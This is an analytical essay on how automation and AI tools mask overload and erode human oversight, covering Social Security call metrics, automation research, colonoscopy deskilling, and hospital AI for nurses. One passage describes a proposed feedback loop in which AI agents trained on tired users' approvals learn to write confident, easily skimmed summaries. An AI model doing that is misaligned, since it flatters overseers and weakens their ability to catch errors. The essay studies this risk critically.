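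Removing such calls from the queue helps if the callers got what they needed. Someone who orders a replacement Medicare card in two minutes gets better service than in 2024 and leaves an employee free to help someone else. But a caller with an unusual problem who hears a stock answer and hangs up also leaves the queue, and the agency's wait-time figures would look the same after either call.

The agency's usual check on quality is a survey that callers can take after speaking to an employee. In 2025, 87% of those who answered the relevant question said that the agency had resolved their problem on first contact. Callers who dealt only with the software don't get the survey. They can leave comments through the agency's website, which collects feedback on all its services together. Between May and September 2025, 3.8 million people hung up on the automated system without completing a task or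 responding.

Even the number of automated calls is uncertain. Until April 2025 the Social Security Administration counted each automated response as a separate call, so one person who asked two questions could appear twice. The audit reports that the agency served 65% more callers in 2025 than in 2024, but the 2025 total includes the months before the correction and may count some callers twice. Figures for 2024 also differ. The auditors put automated calls at about 300,000 a month, while a later table from the agency implies nearly a million a month for the first seven months of that fiscal year.

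### More staff, better software or shorter calls?

The timing suggests several reasons why waits fell. From January to May 2025, the average speed of answer dropped from 29.7 minutes to 11.6, even though the line was losing employees. Demand was easing after a surge that the agency attributed to a new law affecting more than 3 million beneficiaries, and callbacks and automation were keeping people off hold. In July, the agency began moving about 1,000 field-office employees to the telephones each day, and the average fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in one month. According to a CNN report carried by KION, the agency said every type of wait had at least halved in July.

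The auditors credited both the new telephone system and the extra staff. Figures for the following months suggest that employees did more of the additional work than the software did. From October 2025 to April 2026, employees on the national line served 22.9 million callers, 40% more than in the same months two years earlier. Automation served 13.2 million, down from a reported 24.7 million the year before, although the double counting may account for some of that fall.

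Employees also seem to have answered more calls each. Combining the audit with the agency's table gives about 560 answered calls a month for each available employee from October 2024 to April 2025 and about 680 from May to September, an increase of roughly a fifth. The size of the increase is uncertain because the auditors did not verify the staffing numbers, but this is the sort of gain that Oliva and Sterman warn against taking at face value. Better software may have helped employees find answers faster. Automation may have taken some simple calls, though that would normally leave employees with longer ones. Employees may also have been cutting calls short.

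Average handling time would help narrow this down. The agency was publishing it in June 2025 but removed it from its website the next month, along with callback waiting times. KFF Health News reports that Bisignano called the waiting statistics "discouraging" and suggested that they might deter people from calling. The agency kept tracking callback times internally, so its managers still had that signal, but Congress and the public did not. A deliberately withdrawn figure is easier to restore than a masked one, because somebody still has the data.

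Romig and O'Connor write that many of the employees the agency moved to the telephones had never served the public directly and received only a few hours' training before they took calls. This gives some reason to worry about quality. An employee with so little training might take longer on a call or might give a quick wrong answer, and the quick wrong answer would make the productivity figures look better.

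### Work that moved elsewhere

Employees who answer the national line cannot serve visitors to their own offices on the same day. WBHM's *Efforts to shrink Social Security's phone wait times* reports that field-office workers said the transfers were lengthening waits for other services. The agency's managers told the auditors that they were monitoring the offices and had found no major problems, but the auditors did not check this.

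The agency's own table shows that field-office employees answered 20% fewer calls in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year than two years earlier. That drop partly offset the 40% rise in calls answered by employees on the national line, leaving a combined increase of about 12%.

Other figures in the table are evidence against the idea that the agency merely moved its queues. Since 2024, pending disability claims had fallen by 32%, and waits at field offices by 30%. Fewer people were visiting or calling those offices, and calls to the national line were back to their 2024 level. If the software had been turning away huge numbers of people with unsolved problems, many would presumably have called again or gone to an office. But some may have given up, and the agency would have no record of what they had wanted.

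Romig and O'Connor found that while the backlog of initial claims shrank, the number of people waiting for a disability hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, to nearly 344,000. They link the increase to the loss of 13% of the agency's judges. Working through the initial claims may also have contributed, because more decisions produce more refusals, and more than a third of refused applicants appeal. If hurried staff were also refusing people who qualified, that would shrink the claims backlog and add to the hearings backlog, but neither count shows how many decisions were correct.

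### The agency's reply

The Social Security Administration published *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) on the day the audit came out. The agency stressed that the auditors had found its figures accurate, and Bisignano said the result was no surprise. The agency also said the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes to 7, but those figures are for average speed of answer, which counts immediate callbacks as zeros. Warren told Nextgov/FCW that true waits had been more than three times as long as Bisignano claimed.

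Both sides could cite the audit correctly because they were making different claims. Bisignano was right that service had improved during the year and that the agency had calculated its figures correctly. Warren was right that those figures did not measure how long people waited for help. Romig and O'Connor add, citing the Washington Post, that someone removed the total average wait from the audit before publication. That average ranged from 45 minutes to two hours over the year.

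Before a congressional hearing in June, ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reported that critics still argued the agency was shifting its bottlenecks around. Bisignano replied, "People boo at Yankee Stadium, even when they're winning." In August the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that the average speed of answer in July had been 0.6 minutes. That could mean that nearly everyone got through in about half a minute, or that one caller in ten held for six minutes while the other nine waited for a callback. The announcement gave no callback times.

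Even if callers did wait only half a minute, that wouldn't show whether the person or software that took the call gave the right answer. The agency told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of both kinds of calls. If independent reviewers scored a random sample of those transcripts, including calls from people like McGing with unusual questions, the error rate would show how much of the 19% productivity gain came from giving callers less help.

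## Why supervisors of automation can feel less strain as they become less able to step in

Staff complain about their workload when they feel overworked. After an institution automates a task, it can use complaints to detect overload only if supervisors feel more strain as they become less able to catch and correct errors. But automation can reduce both strain and this ability, in which case supervisors would stop complaining just as they became less able to step in. Researchers therefore have to measure the two separately.

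### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why operators become less able to step in. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the equipment and take over when it failed. She argued that automation erodes the abilities operators need for both tasks.

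Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who takes over may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Rarely used knowledge also becomes harder to recall. Operators need to know what the plant is currently doing, and that takes time to learn. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Something unusual has probably gone wrong as well, so taking over requires more skill than normal running.

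Monitoring automation is also hard. In experiments Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to her paper, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller.

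Bainbridge called supervision without the skill to take over "very boring but very responsible", and did not claim that supervisors would feel less strain. She knew of a plant where managers had to attend the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Those operators were clearly unhappy with the arrangement, but a manager is unlikely to have seen their behaviour as a sign of overload. She also mentioned a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision and had the extra work of checking the computer.

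Automation can lighten the work immediately, but skills fade over months or years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were "riding on their skills" from years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire. A drop in complaints could therefore reflect real relief at first, and later the same low number could mask a loss of skill.

### What 18 experiments found

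Later researchers tested these ideas in the laboratory. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that three of them co-wrote. Its main result, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance while it works and makes things worse when it fails.

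Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. Degree of automation has no natural unit, so the researchers ranked the versions within each study, with manual work at the bottom. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A version ranked higher if it did more of the work within a stage or extended to a later stage. In a hospital, an alarm for abnormal symptoms belongs to the first stage and an automatic drug pump to the last.

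They then ranked the results, treating two versions as tied if their difference was not statistically significant, and calculated a rank correlation for each study. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
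| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

Only the gain in routine performance was strong and consistent. Reported workload fell in six studies, did not change in four and rose in two. The researchers gave a p-value of 0.056 for the effect on workload, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But the test statistic they reported with it, 1.28 from 12 studies, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. The evidence that automation makes people feel less strain is therefore weaker than the evidence that it leaves them less able to take over.

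The averages come from different sets of studies, so they can't show whether the same people felt less workload and became worse at taking over. Eight of the studies measured both reported workload and how well people performed by hand after the automation failed. In two of them, both tended to fall as automation increased. In three others, people became worse at taking over but reported no change in workload. The remaining three found no real loss of ability, and reported workload was lower in one, unchanged in another and higher in the third.

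In five of the eight studies, people became less able to step in, and they did not report a heavier workload in any of those five. Complaints would not have revealed this loss, whether strain fell or stayed the same.

The loss seemed to be greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Among studies that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but there were only two such studies, by overlapping teams. A plausible reason is that people remember a situation better when they have to decide what to do about it. They may also turn their attention elsewhere when automation decides for them. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who took up other activities while the car drove itself were less aware of the situation than people driving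 by hand.

### Do the results hold for professionals?

Most participants in the 18 studies were students, and a laboratory experiment can show little about skills that fade over years. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear crews in a full control-room simulator. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

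In reply, Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis included few real operators, but argued that the nuclear study had tested how crews handled a faulty valve while the software guiding them through their procedures kept working. Such software could well improve their response to a fault, though the study did not test how they would cope if the software itself failed. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference.

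The nuclear crews did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation. This suggests that people can sense they have less control even when they are no busier. A complaint form that asks about missed breaks and heavy assignments would not record that feeling, but asking about it directly might.

Less strain doesn't always mean worse performance. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe found that people doing a complex control task reported less workload as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running. Their performance also varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found partly automated driving about as demanding as manual driving.

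### Doctors who work without their AI

One source of evidence is routine colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

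The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

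Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. If that were the whole explanation, detection with AI should have risen above the level before AI, since randomised trials show an average gain of about eight points. Instead it was 25.3%, slightly below that level, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers think the trials may have overstated the benefit by comparing AI with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered. Alternatively, adenomas may have become rarer among the patients, or doctors may have been searching less thoroughly both with and without AI.

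Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The researchers had no data on how long each search took, so they could not separate lost skill from haste. The doctors' total workload may not have risen, because they had stopped doing screening examinations.

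The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss may have involved mainly the less dangerous growths. The study is evidence about the doctors' ability to detect adenomas, but it did not measure how tired or busy they felt, so it cannot show whether they would have complained.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They found no lasting drop in how often the doctors detected a polyp at least 5 mm across.

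| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's detection rate had changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, though the Norwegian measure would miss a loss confined to smaller polyps.

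The two studies also differed in timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about long-term skill, but not about how doctors would perform if the AI failed during a period of regular use. A hospital that used AI for every examination would also have no unaided detection rate to monitor.

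*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. A Norwegian result points the other way, so loss of skill among doctors who use AI is a reasonable concern but not established.

### Does overseeing AI agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities oversight requires. Agents are systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction. The user has to follow a long stream of plans and actions, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read, and approve steps along the way. Constant requests for approval encourage quick, habitual answers. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at it and becomes less able to judge the next result.

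Mitchell and colleagues' position paper contains no new data, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. The colonoscopy study is direct evidence about a professional skill, with the weaknesses already described. The paper also cites early brain-activity measurements from people who wrote essays with AI, and research on the shortcuts developers take when they supervise coding agents. The essay study concerns using AI, not overseeing agents, and developers who take shortcuts may still be able to check properly. To establish the central claim, researchers would need to test how well the same people catch agents' errors before and after months of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on this kind of decline in different workplaces.

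Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, which they call only "potential". If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. The mechanism is plausible because other research has found that people trust and prefer flattering AI models.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. This is a good reason to expect a harder adjustment, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and records would solve the problem, much as Norman hoped better feedback would for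 autopilots. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that users seldom study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them.

The paper also cites early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, such as making people record their own decision before they see the AI's. An institution that judged its software by staff opinion or complaints might therefore remove the features that kept staff alert.

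### When supervision is exhausting

Some people who supervise AI feel more strain. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Symptoms included mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

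According to Particle News' *AI brain fry emerges as oversight of multiple AI tools*, workers whose AI use involved a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with less oversight. People felt more productive as they went from one tool to three, and less productive beyond that. Those with brain fry reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of other workers. If these answers are accurate, strain and errors rose together, and complaints would have been a useful warning.

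The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may both use more tools and feel more tired. Employers may also add to the pressure. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), an extract from the article, describes firms that reward staff for how much AI they use, and says workers find that the tools intensify their work.

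daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents* reports that the same survey also found 15% lower burnout when people used AI to take over repetitive tasks. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that brain fry affected 26% of people in marketing and 18% in software development, but only about 9% of managers and leaders. Managers and leaders, who receive complaints about AI, may therefore be among the least likely to recognise the problem from their own work.

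### When complaints would rise or fall

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much checking supervisors attempt. Suppose each AI tool produces three results an hour, and a proper check takes four minutes. Five tools fill the supervisor's hour, and a sixth brings the total to 72 minutes of work. A supervisor who tries to check everything will be exhausted and may well complain. One who glances at each result for a minute will need only 18 minutes an hour for all six tools, and may find the job easy.

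The evidence suggests different results under different conditions, although nobody has tested all of these side by side.

| Condition | Felt strain | Ability to catch and correct errors | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over repetitive work, and staff spend the saved time on checking | Falls | Holds steady or rises | Fall, because of relief |
| Reliable automation runs a whole task and rarely needs help | Falls or stays the same, with boredom likely | Falls as awareness and practice decline | Fall or stay the same, which masks the loss |
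| Staff try to check the output of many tools | Rises | Falls as fatigue sets in | Rise, and give a useful warning |
| Staff approve the output of many tools with little checking | Stays low | Low, because few errors get a proper look | Stay low, which masks overload |

A team can gradually go from trying to check everything to approving most results at a glance, even if its software and staffing stay the same. The standard time per case falls in a similar way in Oliva and Sterman's model. As the team made this shift, complaints would rise for a few weeks and then fade, although the overload remained.

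## What AI tools do to warning signals on a hospital ward

Hospital wards use separate AI tools to draw up rotas, write notes and monitor heart rhythms. Euronews (2025) reports that hospitals credit such tools with making nurses more efficient and easing burnout and understaffing, while nursing unions say the tools override nurses' expertise and make care worse. Each of these jobs used to produce its own evidence of overload, so one tool could relieve the strain on a ward while another hides a staff shortage there.

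### Scheduling and acuity scoring

An acuity score estimates how much nursing a patient needs. Some hospitals now use software to calculate it, and some also use software to set the number of nurses on each shift. When people make these decisions, a shortage is easy to see because the nurse in charge asks for a certain number of staff and gets fewer.

Suppose the nurse in charge thinks 28 patients need six nurses, but only five are on duty. The ward's records show it is one nurse short. If software then calculates that the same patients need five nurses, the recorded shortage disappears, although nothing on the ward has changed. The software may be right, since a tired nurse can overestimate what patients need. But if it has missed something, such as a confused patient who keeps climbing out of bed, the ward is still a nurse short and its records no longer show it. At the bank Oliva and Sterman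 studied, the falling standard time per case hid a shortage in the same way.

The shortage stays visible if nurses can correct the software's estimate, but many say they can't. In a 2024 survey of more than 2,000 nurses by the union National Nurses United, half said their employer used algorithms to analyse health records, and two-thirds said their own assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's prediction (The Markup, *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care*, 2026). Among nurses whose hospitals used automated systems to predict outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). The union campaigns on this issue, so the nurses who replied may be more critical of AI than most. A disagreement also doesn't show whether the nurse or the computer was right.

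*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, Susan, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the hospital's scheduling system. She finds nobody and works a shift she had asked not to work. Wells and Park write for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, and based Susan on focus groups with nurses. A composite character can't show how common her problem is, but nurses have less reason to complain about their workload if their supervisors can't change the rota.

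Spending on contract nurses can also be a sign of a shortage, because hospitals use them to fill gaps. Becker's (2026) reported in March that the hospital group Mercy had halved these costs through flexible scheduling and AI. The accounts would show the same saving whether the software had matched permanent staff to patients more accurately, which would ease the shortage, or the wards had been running with fewer nurses.

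### Charting and handover

Nurses who fall behind write their notes late or after their shift, so late entries and after-hours charting are signs of overload. Several kinds of software now do part of this writing. *Mercy advances groundbreaking AI tool for nursing through collab* (Taylor, 2025) describes an ambient tool that listens to a nurse's conversation with a patient, with the patient's consent, and turns it into entries in the electronic record. Epic, which makes electronic records, has been testing a tool that suggests and fills in clinical data, according to the American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look*.

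Employers report that AI tools save a lot of time. Fierce Healthcare's *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, an opinion article on the experience of the hospital group Advocate Health, says that more than 80% report meaningful time savings and that after-hours charting is down. Nurses there review and edit every draft. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* credits AI-written care plans at another group, Mercy Health, with cutting the time for end-of-shift notes by 83%. Both accounts come from organisations that favour the technology, but they agree and the claim is plausible.

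Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues (2026) used a better method in *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*. Observers followed nurses in German long-term care through entire shifts before and after the introduction of a speech assistant. The researchers, whose affiliations include the software company voize, looked at documentation time, perceived effort, interruptions and satisfaction. These measures can show whether the assistant eased the burden of paperwork, but not whether nurses used any time saved to check on residents.

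Whether faster charting ends overload depends on what the employer does with the saved time. Schwabe and colleagues say documentation takes up to a third of nurses' working time in long-term care. If the same is true of a hospital nurse with six patients and a 12-hour shift, software that halves the time each patient's notes take would save up to two hours a shift.

| | Notes by hand | Software, same patients | Software, two more patients |
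|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per nurse | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Notes per patient | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time on notes | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Time left for each patient | 80 minutes | 100 minutes | 70 minutes |

In both columns with software, the nurse can finish the notes before going home, so late entries and after-hours charting fall. That drop correctly suggests a lighter workload when the nurse has six patients, because each gets 20 more minutes of the nurse's time, but it is misleading with eight, because each gets ten minutes less than before the hospital bought the software. A hospital could avoid this by keeping the number of patients per nurse fixed. California law limits how many patients a hospital can assign to each nurse, so a hospital there could not use faster charting to justify exceeding the limit.

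Automated handovers may remove a more subtle signal, the gaps in a nurse's notes. After a bad shift, the next nurse often inherits thin notes and blank fields, and can guess from them which patients nobody has had time for. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes software at three Taiwanese hospitals that generates each section of the handover document automatically. A fluent summary after a terrible night could look much like one after a quiet night. This is an inference from how the tool works, and software could instead make the gaps more visible by listing every blank field at the top of the page.

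### Sensors, remote watchers and virtual nurses

The case for sensors that take patients' readings is strong because general wards miss patients who are getting worse. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* cites a study of 49 unplanned transfers to intensive care, which linked 46% of them to insufficient monitoring by nurses. Sensors produce alerts in place of overdue observations, and a hospital can record how long staff take to answer each one.

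Sensors can also add to nurses' work. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* reports that one such system correctly identified a high proportion of the patients who were deteriorating, but a lower proportion of those who were not. Only 38 of the 905 patients deteriorated. If a similar system wrongly raised an alert for one in five of the other 867, nurses would check about 173 patients who were not deteriorating to find at most 38 who were. Complaints might well rise on such a ward. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of American Nurses Enterprise, discusses sepsis alerts and the work a new tool can add to a shift in Hagland's (2026) interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*.

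Some hospitals also use virtual sitters, who watch and talk to patients remotely on a screen, in place of employees who stay in the room with patients who might fall or wander. Ariana Lucio, an El Paso nurse and union member who has protested about staffing, told Semuels (2026), in *Stop Saying There's a Nursing Shortage*, that her hospital increasingly relies on virtual sitters. She said it had also eliminated the ward's clerk and started assigning patients to the charge nurse, who used to be free to help others.

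A remote sitter may notice as quickly as someone in the room that a patient is getting up, but cannot catch the patient. Of the three stages of a rescue, the remote sitter handles "recognise", while "react" is left to the same busy nurses. Before the change, a shortage of sitters would have shown up as unfilled requests. One person watching many screens can fill all the requests, so this signal could disappear while patients wait longer for someone to reach them. The number of falls would still be a useful check, because it depends on how quickly help arrives.

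Wells and Park describe two kinds of virtual nurse. One is a person at an unknown location who interrupts Susan to send her to a patient at risk of falling. The other is a program that talks patients through their discharge. An elderly man who does not understand how to arrange his follow-up appointments throws a shoe at its screen. Most patients' confusion would be harder to notice. If the hospital counts completed discharge conversations, it can count a patient who has understood nothing as a success until he misses an appointment or returns to hospital.

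### The telemetry technicians in Springfield, Ohio

In November 2026, news emerged that Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center was phasing out its telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on a bank of monitors. *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of them will lose their jobs. The hospital calls the change an upgrade that will "bring critical information closer to the bedside" and support a more direct response to patients. A representative of the technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, said it was meeting administrators to determine next steps.

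Wilkins, a journalist at Futurism, warns that the change could lead to more false alarms for nurses, greater exposure to internet failures and less vigilance. The evidence for these risks comes from general research on automation, not from Springfield. A local resident commented online that nurses at the hospital expected more work, but this is a second-hand account.

The hospital's job advertisement, Mercy Health's *Telemetry Tech*, lists the technicians' duties as interpreting the monitors, reporting changes in rhythm, documenting them and supporting the nurses. A technician who phones the ward about a dangerous rhythm also finds out whether anybody picks up. If nobody does, the technician can try someone else, and will remember that the ward was too busy to answer. When an alert goes straight to the nurse's device, a missed alert may leave only a line in a log. The log could be more accurate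 than a technician's memory, but the hospital learns from it only if someone reads it. Direct alerts could also be faster when the nurse is free. The hospital has not yet completed the change, so there are no results to judge.

### How CONCERN detects nurses' worry

Experienced nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change. CONCERN is an early warning system that picks up this signal, which hospitals used to make little use of. Nurses may write comments in the record, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that other staff rarely view them. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* reports that nurses also struggle to justify their concern to a doctor when the numbers still look normal.

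Worried nurses, however, check the patient more often and at unusual times, and every check leaves an entry in the electronic record. CONCERN uses machine learning to recognise these patterns. It produces a new score each hour and shows the care team a green, yellow or red label for low, increased or high risk. Its lead researcher, Rossetti (2026), explains in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* that the extra checks predict adverse events over the next two days.

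Her team tested the system in 74 units of four American hospitals between October 2020 and October 2022, randomly assigning each unit to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. The trial included 60,893 hospital stays by adults and excluded patients who had asked not to be resuscitated. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 0.64 times as high in the CONCERN units (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), according to Liu's summary for JournalFeed. Rossetti reports that patients' stays were also more than half a day shorter on average.

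Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology, but a large randomised trial is much stronger evidence than most hospital AI has. The result suggests that nurses had been noticing danger but their colleagues had not been finding out in time. CONCERN improves the "relay" stage of a rescue without taking work away from nurses, and it is the clearest case of AI creating a new warning signal on a ward.

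The system still misses many patients who deteriorate. Its recall, the share of real cases it detects, was 64% in acute care units and 59% in intensive care. Rossetti reports accuracy above 97%, but that figure is less informative because few patients deteriorate, so a model that classified every patient as safe would also score highly.

### What automated charting could do to CONCERN

CONCERN depends on nurses entering data when they are worried. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the "CONCERN Early Warning System would not work without" nurses' decisions and expertise. The trial did not test automated charting, and it ended three years before Taylor described Microsoft's tool as the first ambient AI for nurses on the market. The effect of combining CONCERN with automated charting can therefore only be inferred.

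Suppose a nurse normally records a patient's vital signs six times a day, but takes four extra sets when worried. The model can detect the increase. If a sensor takes readings every five minutes, the record contains 288 sets a day and the nurse no longer needs to enter extra ones. The record is far more complete, but it no longer shows when the nurse is worried. Rossetti similarly points out that when hospitals require nurses to record the same things for every patient, the entries vary too little to carry a statistical signal.

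The effect would depend on the kind of automation. An ambient tool that creates an entry whenever a nurse visits a patient could preserve the pattern, or even record visits that nurses used to leave out. A tool that fills in routine data by itself would probably weaken the pattern. Software that writes the comments might add or remove phrases that show concern.

Developers could label each entry as made by a nurse or a machine, then retrain the model on the nurses' entries. They could also rely more on vital signs, which sensors would supply more often and sooner. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that common scores based on vital signs and laboratory results often detect fewer than 25% of events, partly because staff enter the data late or inconsistently. Automated readings might improve those scores while weakening CONCERN, and only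 a trial could establish whether patients would be better off.

Overload could undermine CONCERN even if nurses keep charting by hand. A nurse with too many patients may be worried about one of them but have no time for extra checks. The record would then look like that of a nurse who isn't worried, and the model could show a green label. The signal would then be weakest on the shifts when patients most needed it. The trial's main results can't show whether this happens, because they combine well-staffed and badly staffed shifts. Researchers could test it by comparing the system's recall on well-staffed shifts with its recall on badly staffed ones.

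### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

In May 2026, Montefiore Medical Center in New York told 12 nurses that it would eliminate their jobs in July. They worked in utilisation review, reading patients' records to show insurers that care was medically necessary. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the nurses believe software from Datavant will do their work.

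The New York State Nurses Association, which represents them, says the hospital is replacing nurses with AI and that patients could suffer. The union's statement, *Bronx needs real nurses, not AI*, says the nurses also use their clinical judgement to review insurance denials. A union official told TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) that the layoffs violate AI safeguards the nurses had won in a 41-day strike a few months earlier. Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. According to one of the nurses, managers have said it isn't AI. The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* points out that Datavant's website calls the company an AI platform.

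These nurses did not care for patients at the bedside, so their departure does not directly change the number of patients per ward nurse. But they read whole records, so they may have noticed delayed tests or unsafe discharge plans that the ward had missed. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at the hospital for 39 years, said most of her cases were complex and did not fit a template. If the software only selects documents and sends them to the insurer, the hospital loses that incidental check. No published figures show how often the nurses caught such problems, so the size of the loss is unknown. Montefiore will still have one reliable signal, because insurers will refuse to pay if the paperwork is poor, but those refusals would not alert it to a patient who went home too early.

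The Real News Network reports that the nurses thought the tool was there to help with the backlog from the strike. They were told to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal, and the layoffs followed. If that account is right, a tool that staff saw as relief for a temporary overload became a reason to cut permanent staff.

### Kaiser's advice nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, employs nurses who advise patients by phone. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes. They said that call length affected a monthly performance score, and that software also predicted each day whether they were being unproductive. They used to get about ten minutes after a call to finish their notes, and now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy. The nurses said Kaiser spent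 several months in 2024 testing an AI tool that rated their empathy and tone of voice.

Kaiser denies using average handling time to assess performance or to enforce limits on calls. It says people oversee its tools and that it puts patient safety first, but it declined to answer questions about the empathy tool.

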